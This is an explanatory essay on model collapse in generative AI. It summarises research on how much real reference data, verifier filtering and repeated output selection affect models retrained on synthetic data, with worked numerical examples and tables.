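These experiments differ greatly from the training of a frontier system. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, some 32,000 times as many as TinyStories contains, and web text is far more varied than stories for kindergarteners. But developers keep their old data, so accumulation describes their practice better than replacement does.

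However, keeping old text protects only the knowledge it contains. A web crawl from 2021 has no record of later events, so a model can learn about those only from new reference data.

### How much reference data is enough?

No theorem gives a single percentage of real data that would protect every model. The answer depends on the kind of model and on what one wants to prevent.

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) reports the smallest amount of real data that can prevent collapse. It studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes coin flips and bell curves. These models collapse when they are trained by maximum likelihood only on data they generated themselves. Adding one data point from the true source in every generation can prevent this, even if the synthetic sample is enormous. That is surprising, since one point among a billion would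 normally make almost no difference in statistics.

With M synthetic points, chance moves the parameters in each generation by a random amount whose variance is proportional to 1/M. The outside point pulls them towards the truth by an amount also proportional to 1/M. A larger sample weakens the pull, but it reduces the variance of the random movement by the same factor, so the outside point still limits the drift.

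However, preventing collapse in this sense only means that the model never gets permanently stuck. It can still lose most of its rare facts. Suppose we add a single real document to the 1,000 synthetic ones in each generation of the earlier example. In the long run, two documents drawn at random from the model will be identical about one time in three, compared with one in 1,000 at the start. With 100 real documents per generation, the figure is about one in 160.

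Jangjoo and colleagues also acknowledge that large neural networks have far more parameters than the classical statistics behind their proof assumes. Their theorem is no reason to think that one human-written page would protect a frontier model.

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, asked how quickly a model can keep improving. In their setting, everything accumulates and a fraction α of each new batch is fresh reference data. They proved that the distance between the model and the true distribution after t rounds is at most a constant times

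t^(−min(p, α))

apart from a logarithmic factor when p and α are equal. Here p describes how fast the same model learns from clean data. If the fraction of reference data is larger than p, the synthetic data do not reduce the guaranteed speed at all. If it is smaller, it sets the speed.

The slowdown can be very large. On clean data, a model with p = 0.5 needs four times as many rounds to halve its error. With 10% reference data, the guarantee becomes t^(−0.1), and halving the error takes 1,024 times as many rounds. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so a model could do better, but simple models in the paper's simulations learned at roughly the predicted speeds.

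Wang and colleagues also finetuned a 125-million-parameter language model for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text. With no reference data, the variety of its output fell almost to zero and its perplexity got steadily worse, but with 10% reference data its output stayed varied and its perplexity kept improving. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, because the −log p loss used to train language models does not satisfy its assumptions. The theorem also leaves out the people and programs that choose which outputs to publish or train on.

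Mark Lee's estimate that 10% human data is enough agrees with this experiment and the one in Nature. But both experiments used models of 125 million parameters, and neither tested a share between zero and 10%. So although 10% worked in both, the real threshold might be lower for these models and different for larger ones.

The share of reference data may not need to stay above a fixed level. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that maximum likelihood training on accumulating data can avoid collapse while the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Their proof relies on standard statistical assumptions, and the samples need only grow very slowly with the number of generations. They also constructed models that break these assumptions and collapse arbitrarily quickly, even though they would learn correctly from real data. These constructions are artificial,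 but they show that a method that works on real data can still fail when trained on its own outputs. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis on linear regression and bell curves, likewise found that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or the developer retains them.

These results all concern a single line of models, but web text comes from many. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, studied networks of models that train on one another's outputs and found that collapse depends on which models train on which. A model that trains only on its own outputs collapses. A second model that trains on those outputs collapses too, even if it also uses data from a stable source, because the first model's growing errors reach it. A model can train on purely synthetic data without collapsing if all its sources trace back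 to something stable, such as natural data or a model that no longer changes.

This would explain why distillation from a fixed teacher works. The proofs apply to linear regression and related statistical methods, where every model is fitted to learn the same thing. Web data is messier, but the result suggests that developers should consider the source of their synthetic data as well as the amount.

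Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, collect the remedies that researchers have proposed:

- accumulating real data instead of replacing them
- keeping the share of real data high enough
- using watermarks (hidden statistical marks in machine text) to find synthetic data and filter them out
- generating more varied outputs
- adjusting how strongly training penalises extreme parameter values

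They also describe collapse as generally irreversible and recovery as "nearly impossible", which is too strong for most of the situations above. A model can't recover a lost fact from its own outputs, but a developer who still has the original documents can train a new model on them.

Their review also states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, which seems to contradict the results on accumulation. The disagreement is partly due to different uses of the word "collapse".

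### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Two of the four authors, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so they are not neutral in the dispute. Still, the definitions are easy to tell apart, and each fits a different example.

| What counts as collapse | An example |
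|---|---|
| Error on real data rises catastrophically | Story models at temperature 0.3 under replacement |
| Error rises at all compared with training on real data alone | Linear regression with accumulated data, up to 64% worse |
| Error grows without limit | Linear regression with replaced data |
| Variance shrinks towards zero | The refitted bell curve |
| Additional data help less than they used to | Training on synthetic text that lacks the rare parts of human text |
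| Whole types of output vanish or blur together | Face generators under replacement, which ended up producing a single type of face |
| Rare material disappears | Facts that appear in only one document |
| Material appears that the real data would never contain | Jackrabbits with blue tails |

Linear regression with accumulated data collapses under some of these definitions but not others. Its error is higher than with real data alone, but it stays below a fixed limit.

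Researchers have disagreed about whether the same graph shows collapse because they define collapse differently. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on accumulating data and found that its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the images had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

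The definition of collapse can also shift within one paper. In a 2023 version of their work, Shumailov and colleagues defined it as losing rare material and blurring different types together, but then proved that the error of a repeatedly refitted bell curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the mean drifting, not from the loss of rare values.

Even that result depends on how the proof estimates the variance, which is by dividing by one less than the sample size. With the maximum likelihood estimate used above, the curve narrows so quickly that its mean soon stops moving, and the expected error stays bounded. By the third definition in the table, this curve hasn't collapsed, even though it has lost more variety than the one in the proof.

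Some of the strongest warnings about model collapse define it strictly. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Dohmatob and colleagues as writing that collapse generally persists when developers mix real and synthetic data, unless the synthetic share approaches zero. If collapse means any lasting loss compared with training on real data, this claim is compatible with a proof that the loss stays small. But Dohmatob and colleagues also call the loss "critical", and a definition of collapse can't determine how large the loss will be for a frontier model.

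*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of model collapse. In 2026 Wu and colleagues used their own definition, under which a model collapses if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data.

Other disagreements are about facts nobody knows, such as whether human text will shrink to a negligible share of the web, and how well developers will find it if it does. Schaeffer and colleagues expect frontier models to avoid both a catastrophic and an unlimited rise in error, because developers keep their old data and filter new data better over time. They also argue that total collapse is much too slow to matter. In the simplest model, the number of generations it takes grows with the sample size, and developers have trillions of tokens.

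That argument doesn't apply to rare material, which starts to disappear in the first generation. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some of it and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly. The language-model experiments described here do little to answer those questions, because they measured average loss or counted distinct phrases. If a model forgets a fact that appears in one document in a million, its average loss barely changes. To detect the damage, researchers would have to test each generation on particular rare facts and count how many it still gets right.

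## Can checking and filtering keep synthetic data accurate?

Most of the experiments above trained models on outputs that nobody had checked. Developers usually check outputs first and discard many of them. If the checker can recognise mistakes that the model can't, the remaining data will be more accurate than the model's unfiltered outputs.

### How a verifier adds information

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 665 of the 700 right ones and 30 of the 300 wrong ones. The developer keeps 695 answers, about 96% of which are right.

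Now suppose the verifier shares the model's mistakes and accepts 95% of the wrong answers too. The developer keeps 665 right answers and 285 wrong ones, so the data are still 70% right. In general,

odds of a right answer after filtering = odds before × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

The first verifier multiplies the odds by 9.5 and the second by 1. Strictness alone doesn't raise this multiplier. A verifier that accepts 9.5% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones also multiplies the odds by 9.5, but the model has to write ten times as many answers to produce the same amount of data.

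The new information in filtered data comes from whatever the verifier uses to tell right answers from wrong ones. A unit test gets it from running the program, and a proof checker gets it from rules of logic that people wrote down. A second language model adds little if it learned the same myths from the same web pages. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* points out that people can check AI-written examples fairly easily but find it hard to write good ones from scratch. A developer can therefore afford to check far more text than it could pay people to write.

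A verifier doesn't have to be very good to help. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested this with a small model that did arithmetic. Without verification, a new model trained on 10 million of its answers did worse than the original, despite having 50 times as much training data. With verification, a new model trained on 10 million answers overtook the original when the verifier's quality reached about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 means selecting at random and 1 means a perfect check.

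The gain from filtering may not repeat in the next generation. The 30 wrong answers that got through may have something in common that the verifier can't detect. If the next model makes only mistakes of that kind, the verifier will accept them all. If the verifier also keeps rejecting 5% of right answers at random, the share of right answers falls from 96% to 93% over ten more rounds.

Filtering also changes the mix of questions in the data. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 45% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is still 70%, but about 65% of the answers the first verifier accepts are for easy questions. A developer can correct this by keeping the same number of answers for each kind of question.

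### What developers do

The largest use of synthetic data by volume is probably rephrasing web pages for pretraining. Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open AI models, reports in its playbook on synthetic data that NVIDIA had language models rephrase about 2 trillion tokens of web text for its Nemotron-CC dataset, and that the Chinese company Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of reasoning text for its GLM-4.5 models.

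Other developers have models write new textbook-style text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, say Microsoft pioneered this approach with its phi models, which began in 2023. They report that Microsoft's researchers later argued, in describing Phi-4, that such data especially improve reasoning, but acknowledged that they are weakly grounded in fact and may lead a model to make things up more often.

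In post-training, a stronger model often writes the example answers. In an early case that Transformer describes, Stanford researchers finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Meta model on 52,000 examples written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Almost all the post-training data for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 came from other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that NVIDIA has used to build datasets for its Nemotron models. The tool can, for example, produce data for teaching a model to turn requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. It picks a database layout, and a model writes a plausible user request and then a query to answer it. A validator checks that the query is valid SQL, and another model scores it against a rubric. The tool sets aside records that fail and notes the reason. A valid query can still answer the wrong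 question, so the accuracy of the data depends partly on a model's judgment.

For mathematics and programming, developers use reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The model writes many solutions to a problem, and a program compares the final answers with a known answer from outside the model or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the successful solutions more probable. These checks can miss errors, since a solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. If the model writes both the code and the tests, it may misread the task in the same way both times, and the wrong program will pass.

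### Gains and losses in pretraining

Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their human text came from unfiltered Common Crawl, and a 7-billion-parameter model produced three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in cleaner prose, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and textbook chapters based on keywords from the crawl. They measured the models' loss on other, mostly human text.

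With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on web text. Textbook chapters alone were clearly worse, and a mixture with one-third textbook chapters beat web text only after about 20 billion tokens. This fits the earlier point that rephrased pages bring in facts from outside the model, while chapters written from a keyword don't.

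The comparison text was unfiltered, so some of the speed-up may come from tidying the text, which ordinary filtering could also do. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Hugging Face, used web text that a classifier had already selected for educational value. A small model rewrote these pages in four formats. The researchers then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks.

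| Format of the rewritten pages | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The selected web text alone scored 11.82, so even purely synthetic versions scored higher than their source. DCLM, the best web dataset in the comparison, scored 13.77. Replacing half of the selected text with rewritten versions of pages that the classifier had rated poor raised the score from 11.82 to 12.99.

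The two studies found different best mixtures. Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text converged on about 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores with 60 to 80% synthetic text, although every share they tried from 10 to 90% helped. The different measures may explain much of the gap. A model that has seen too little ordinary human text tends to have a higher loss on it, whereas many benchmarks consist of questions and answers, which the rewritten pages resemble. Niklaus and colleagues warn against treating a match with the benchmark's format as evidence that the data is better in general.

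They also found that models trained partly on synthetic text did worse than models trained on DCLM on two tests of everyday common sense, HellaSwag and PIQA. With the table format, the HellaSwag score fell from 9.25 to 7.66, though the score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, rose by almost 19 points.

Higher scores don't show that the training data was accurate. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 mathematical problems generated by each of two models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. Every Qwen 3 problem had a separate solution section, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's data still performed better, which the researchers attribute to its greater variety. Of Qwen 3's 1,000 outputs, 115 opened with identical text, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. A filter that required complete solutions would have removed about a third of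 the more useful dataset.

Neither study tested whether the trained models repeated false statements from the synthetic text. Each also covers only one generation of synthetic data, so neither can show whether errors grow when the resulting models generate the next dataset.

### Verification over many rounds

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when a developer repeatedly generates synthetic data, checks it and retrains. They used linear regression, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues did in their work on accumulating data. The verifier has an estimate of the correct parameters, which may be wrong, and accepts a synthetic data point if it lies close enough to what that estimate predicts.

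In a single round, filtering removes some of the random error that the model picked up from its small original dataset, but it also pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate of the right answer. If that estimate is nearly right, filtering removes more error than it adds, and the new model is more accurate.

Over many rounds, the pull wins. Yi and colleagues proved that after k rounds the expected squared distance between the model and the verifier's belief is at most

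ρ^(2k) × (starting squared distance) + noise

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The noise disappears if the amount of verified data keeps growing. The model then ends up at the verifier's belief, whatever the original data said. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change where it ends up.

For example, suppose the correct value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model's estimate starts at 7. If each round halves the distance to 11, the model's estimate moves to 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75. Its error falls from 3 to 1 to 0, then rises towards 1. A developer who stopped after two rounds would conclude that the method works perfectly. If the model had started at 10.5, every round would have made it worse.

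Yi and colleagues then tried the method on an image generator trained on only 500 real images of handwritten digits. Their verifier was a classifier trained on 60,000 real images to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round they kept the 10% of images that it rated most realistic, selecting separately for each digit so that easily drawn digits wouldn't dominate. After 40 rounds the generator scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Without the verifier, the images deteriorated badly, and with verifiers that had seen fewer real images, progress stopped early or reversed. The generator therefore improved by learning indirectly from the real images the verifier had seen.

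They found something similar with a 135-million-parameter language model that summarised news articles. In each of 15 rounds, they kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with summaries written by people. The model's scores rose and then levelled off, while an unfiltered version's scores fluctuated around their starting point. This verifier relied on the human-written summaries, which a developer generating new material wouldn't have.

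Yi and colleagues conclude that a perfectly unbiased verifier is unrealistic and that the verifier's bias will eventually stop the improvement, though the PieFed post *Common misconception* cites their paper to support its claim that model collapse is largely solved. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models trained on mathematical reasoning. When a reward model filtered the data and every round used the same amount, performance rose at first and then fell. Increasing the amount each round mostly prevented the decline, though some models still got worse after very long finetuning.

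Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, tested repeated finetuning on five open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote new questions in mathematics and science, and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini verified the answers. In each round, the researchers added 500 verified examples to the human data and finetuned the original model on all the data collected so far.

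Checking the answers prevented a collapse, and after five rounds the models did slightly better than at the start. But with two common ways of generating questions, the extra data left them scoring 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points lower on average than models finetuned on the human data alone.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the choice of questions was to blame. Using a rough statistical model of skills, they estimate that synthetic training made one Llama model better at what it was already good at, such as problems about money, and worse at weak subjects such as algebra. Their method, KITE, generates questions about a model's weak points and keeps those for which the model's sampled answers vary moderately. Models trained this way scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than those trained on human data alone. In a longer test with one model, scores kept rising over nine rounds, but by less and less.

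The gains are small, and Luo and colleagues don't claim a significant one on the hardest science test. They also concede that using gpt-5-mini as the verifier brings in some of a stronger model's knowledge. All the methods used the same verifier, so it doesn't explain why KITE did better than the others. But the experiment can't show whether any of the five models would have improved by checking its own answers.

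### Rising scores across the industry

The best models have kept improving while synthetic data has been common in pretraining, which suggests that training on it does not generally ruin models. Greco and colleagues write that rephrased and augmented web text commonly contributes tens of billions to trillions of tokens to pretraining. Over the same years, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

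This is strong evidence against general decay, at least for the way frontier developers use synthetic data. It doesn't show whether synthetic data caused the improvement, because developers also used more computing power, better training methods and new human data. Those changes could have raised scores even if synthetic data did some damage. A record of the best scores also leaves out failures, since developers may not release a new model that is worse.

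The index also covers only what benchmarks measure, which is mostly questions with known answers. Verifiers work best on those questions. The index would still go up if a model got much better at mathematics but lost obscure facts or wrote more monotonous prose.

### Questions without an automatic check

People can check the date of a battle against independent records, but records don't settle who was most to blame for the war, whether a tax is fair or which of two poems is better. Yi and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with automatic rewards avoids this problem by keeping to domains with clearly checkable results. Luo and colleagues left law, business and philosophy out of one of their benchmarks to focus on reasoning in mathematics and science. We therefore have much less evidence about repeated training on contested subjects.

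Checking that answers are correct doesn't necessarily keep a model's preferences out of them either. Xie and Hu describe experiments on "subliminal learning", in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. They filtered the data for proper formatting and finetuned a second model on it. The second model also came to prefer owls, but only if both models started from the same base model.

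On a contested question, a verifier relies on human judgment, whether it is a rater or a model applying principles that people wrote. If it is 9.5 times as likely to accept an answer from one side as from the other, filtering multiplies the odds in favour of that side by 9.5, whether or not its answers are better. Yi and colleagues define a verifier's bias as the distance between its belief and the truth, but they acknowledge that for natural language a single true model may not exist. People who disagree about the right answer to a political question will therefore also disagree about whether the verifier is biased.

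## Does selecting which outputs to keep build in the selector's taste?

On contested questions, a selector's mild preference changes the data only slightly in one generation. But if the same selector chooses in every generation, the changes all push the data in the same direction and add up in a fairly simple mathematical way.

### How a preference becomes a probability

Most of this research describes choices with the Bradley–Terry rule, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output x has a reward r(x), a number that is higher the more the selector likes x. The selector picks A over B with probability

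P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp(r) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power r. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If they are equal, each output wins half the time, and if A's reward is 0.405 higher, A wins 60% of the time. The 60% can describe one person who wavers or a crowd in which six people in ten prefer A.

The rule extends to a choice among K candidates:

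P(x₁ wins) = exp(r(x₁)) / (exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K)))

The image generator Midjourney, for example, shows users four pictures and lets them pick one to enlarge, so K is 4. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the rule can't describe such preferences.

### What repeated selection does

Suppose the next model trains only on the selected outputs and learns their proportions perfectly. Then

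next probability of x = current probability of x × weight of x

The weight is K times the chance that the selector picks x over K − 1 other outputs from the same model. Outputs that the selector ranks above the model's typical output have a weight above 1, so they become more common.

Take a model whose outputs are of two kinds, A and B, in equal numbers. The selector sees random pairs, and A wins 60% of the mixed ones. If A's share is p, a fraction 2p(1 − p) of all pairs are mixed. Tossing a coin would pick A from half of those, and this selector picks A from 60%, so A gains 0.1 × 2p(1 − p) in each round:

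p′ = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

A's share is 55% after one round and about 89% after ten. The selector still prefers A by only 60 to 40, so the model has become far more one-sided than the selector. This amplification can happen without the selector changing their mind or intending to push the model in any direction.

Choosing from more candidates speeds this up. With four candidates, A's share after one round is 57.5%. With a very large number, each round multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, and A's share reaches 98% after ten rounds.

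### Selection as hidden preference training

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues proved general versions of these results in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). They had in mind collections such as JourneyDB, which contains Midjourney images that users chose to enlarge. A developer who trains on such a collection never sees the rejected images and may not think of the training as involving preferences.

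They showed that it optimises preferences anyway. With many candidates, the weight of x approaches exp(r(x)) divided by the average of exp(r) over the model's outputs. After t rounds, the probability of x is therefore proportional to

starting probability of x × exp(t × r(x))

Ordinary preference training with a reward model aims at almost the same formula, with 1/β in place of t, where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ten rounds of selection therefore have the same effect as one preference training run with β = 0.1.

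Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

((K − 1) / K) × (variance of exp(r)) / (largest value of exp(r))

Expected reward can stop rising only when the variance in reward reaches zero, meaning all remaining outputs please the selector equally. It rises to its maximum, and the outputs stop varying in whatever the selector cares about.

Outputs can stay varied in traits the selector doesn't score. In the limit of repeated selection and retraining, the model produces only the top-scoring outputs, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. If a selector scores stories only on whether they end happily, sad endings vanish, but the plots of the happy stories stay as varied as they were. In practice, training on finite samples would remove some of that variety too.

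Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500, using a classifier's scores in place of a person's taste. When the score was the probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator ended up making airplanes.

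The researchers also tried rewarding images that the classifier was confident about, whichever class they belonged to. The classes still became more and more unequal, presumably because some are easier for the classifier to recognise. A developer who selects only for quality can therefore introduce a slant by accident if the measure of quality favours one side.

The selector also does not have to be the developer. Ferbach and colleagues point to LAION-Aesthetics, an image collection selected by a model trained on people's ratings. The documentation for those ratings includes a warning that most of the raters were from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. If the theory is right, a model trained repeatedly on such data would move towards those raters' taste, which may differ from the developer's.

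### How much reference data holds the taste back?

When Ferbach and colleagues used two-thirds real images in each round, the ten classes stayed roughly equal. The average reward still rose at first, then levelled off. The same thing happens in the example with A and B. If half of each round's data is reference data split 50:50, the update becomes

p′ = 0.25 + 0.5 × (p + 0.2p(1 − p))

and A's share settles near 55%. The reference data pull the mix back towards 50:50 in every round, and at 55% that pull exactly cancels the selector's push. The selector has had some effect, but it stops growing.

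The table shows where A's share settles with other amounts of reference data, all split 50:50.

| Share of reference data | Selector chooses between two | Selector chooses among very many |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 51% |
| 50% | 55% | 59% |
| 10% | 79% | 87% |
| 1% | 98% | 99% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

In the experiments on unselected outputs, 10% reference data kept small language models from getting much worse. Here, with selection, the same 10% still lets a selector with a mild preference determine most of the output. Enough human text to protect accuracy may therefore be far too little to prevent a slant.

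Keeping all the old data puts a limit on random error but not on the effect of selection. Suppose a developer starts with one batch split 50:50, adds an equally large batch of selected outputs each round, and trains on everything.

| Rounds | A's share if only selected outputs are used | A's share if all data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 89% | 60% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 70% |
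| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 79% |

Random errors partly cancel, but a selector's taste shifts the outputs in the same direction each time, so the total effect grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit. But it grows so slowly that keeping old data helps a great deal over the number of generations any developer is likely to train.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data as long as selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of outputs the selector chooses from. With four images to choose from, the limit is a quarter. Above the limit their proof no longer applies, although the model may still stabilize, as it does in the example.

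Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, give a formula for where it settles when the selector has a fixed taste and very many candidates. If η is the share of selected outputs in the training data,

final share of x = (1 − η) × (reference share of x) × Z / (Z − η × exp(r(x)))

where Z is the average of exp(r) over the final outputs. A higher reward makes the denominator smaller and the final share larger. No share can fall below (1 − η) times its share of the reference data, however much the selector dislikes it. With 10% reference data split 50:50, for instance, B always keeps at least 5%.

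The content of the reference data therefore matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues tried to keep four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes each above 8% of the output while simulated users preferred airplanes. All four fell below 8% with 50% reference data spread evenly over the classes, but stayed above it with 33% reference data chosen to favour them. Compiling the reference data is thus a second way to shape the model, in addition to selecting its outputs.

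### When the owner selects first and the public second

Often, a developer decides which outputs to train on, and the public then decides which of the new model's outputs to share, save or upvote. Some of the outputs the public picks later become training data. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models this as a repeated sequence in which the developer selects first and the public second. In the model, both choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, their tastes never change, and the original human data shrink to a negligible share of the training data.

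The outcome depends on how far the two sides' favourites, meaning the outputs with the highest reward, coincide:

- If the owner and the public have the same favourites, the model ends up producing only those. Agreement makes variety disappear faster.
- If their favourites overlap without being identical, only the overlap survives.
- If they have no favourites in common, the model ends up producing only the owner's favourites, and among these only the ones the public likes best.

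Suppose the owner likes polite answers best and the public likes funny ones best. If some answers are both, the model ends up giving only those. If no answer can be both, the model gives polite answers, and the public's influence only makes them as funny as polite answers can be.

Falahati and colleagues then proved an impossibility theorem. Whenever the two sides' favourites differ, they argue, no process of this kind can have all of the following properties:

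- **Variety:** outputs that are favourites of only the owner survive, and so do outputs that are favourites of only the public.
- **Equal influence:** exchanging the two sides' tastes would leave the result unchanged.
- **Independence from the start:** the final mix doesn't depend on the mix the first model produced.

Designers would then have to decide which of these to give up. For instance, a process that ends up keeping only what both sides like treats the sides equally but loses everything that only one of them loves.

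At face value, the result for opposed tastes is the best theoretical support for the claim that makers' tastes prevail, because the public could choose only from outputs the maker had already selected.

However, the paper's equations don't seem to support this. In the simplified process that Falahati and colleagues say they analyse, each new model exactly reproduces the owner's selection from the previous model's outputs. The public's selection never reaches a later model, so the owner would decide everything, including the choice among the owner's own favourites. If the public's selection feeds into the next round, the two sides' weights multiply, and with many candidates the order in which they choose makes no difference.

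Suppose the owner favours A by odds of 1.5 to 1 and the public favours B by 2 to 1. The public's preference is stronger, so each round multiplies the odds of A by 1.5/2 = 0.75. After ten rounds, A's share falls from 50% to about 5%, even though the owner chose first every time.

The paper's experiments don't settle the matter. In a simulation with points on a plane, the owner's region won, but both sides had equally strong tastes, so the simulation didn't test what happens when the public's tastes are stronger. The second experiment trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to write replies, with the two sides preferring different lengths. The public wanted five or six words. The paper gives the owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. The replies settled at around four words, which favors the owner only if the second range is correct.

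An owner who deletes some kinds of output entirely prevails, because the public can't select outputs it never sees. The Bradley–Terry rule gives every output some chance of selection, so it describes a preference rather than a ban. The theory therefore supports the claim that selection builds in makers' tastes where makers impose bans or where the public's choices never enter training. In other cases, the result depends on whose preference is stronger and how much reference data there is.

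### Letting several tastes take turns

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), by four of the same researchers, studies an arrangement that preserves more variety. Each time someone selects an output, chance decides which of two tastes applies, one with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. An output now has to please only one side. They proved that if the tastes are different enough and there are many candidates, both sides' favourites survive, in proportions close to q and 1 − q.

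With two kinds of output, two equally strong opposite tastes and many candidates, the mix settles at 50:50 from any start that includes both kinds. Both kinds survive, neither taste has an advantage, and the starting proportions don't matter. This result is hard to reconcile with the impossibility theorem in its general form. The theorem seems to apply only to selectors who act one after the other.

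The number of candidates matters more here than the proportions suggest. Suppose both tastes are very strong and one kind of output has become rare. A choice among K candidates gives that kind K chances to appear, but it wins only when someone who prefers it is choosing. If such people make a fraction q of the choices, its share changes by a factor of about K × q. It recovers if K × q is above 1 and dies out otherwise. When people choose between two answers, the kind therefore dies out if those who prefer it make less than half of the choices.

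In the researchers' own image experiment, a minority's favourites also almost vanished. When each of two tastes determined half of the selections, the entropy of the image classes was 1.10 (in natural-logarithm units, where an even spread over ten classes gives 2.30). When one taste determined only 30%, the entropy was 0.04, far below the 0.61 that a 30:70 mixture would have given. Adding more tastes with equal shares of the selections increased the variety, and with five tastes the entropy rose to 1.69.

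A company that hires raters with different views doesn't automatically get a model that reflects them all. The outcome depends on how many answers each rater compares and how evenly the views are represented. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) also studies selectors who disagree. It reports that small changes in their rewards make the outcome unstable in some forms of retraining but not in others.

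### When users come to like what the model produces

People may also adapt to a model. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which writing with an opinionated AI assistant shifted people's opinions on the topic. In their own mathematical model, users' taste moves slightly in each round towards the average of the AI's current outputs, and the users then select the next round's data.

This can amplify a lean that no selector started with. Suppose a model happens to produce slightly more A than B, and its users have no preference between them. If their tastes never changed, they would select at random, and the mix would stay the same on average. But if seeing more A makes them like it a little better, they begin to favor it when selecting, the next model produces more of it, and they come to like it even more.

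Wei and colleagues proved that, without reference data, any distinct kind of output can take over completely if the model and its users both start close enough to it. An early advantage then becomes permanent. Users would be content with the result, and a survey would show that the model suits them well, but they might have been just as content with another kind of output.

With enough reference data, however, the system reaches the same outcome from any starting point. How much is enough remains unclear, because the condition in the proof is extremely conservative. It requires more than five-sixths of the training data to be reference data even if users have almost no preferences. With preferences as strong as those in the main experiment, it would allow fewer than one in ten billion training examples to be selected outputs.

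Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator for 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, with a formula in place of real users. Without reference data, an initial preference for airplanes raised their share of the images from about 10% to over 95%, and an initial preference for cats led to mostly cats. With 90% reference data, the classes stayed nearly equal in both cases.

This shows that selection can come to dominate a model's output, but it is weak evidence about the effect of drifting tastes. The simulated users moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so they covered less than a fifth of the distance in 20 rounds. Users with fixed tastes would have produced much the same result.

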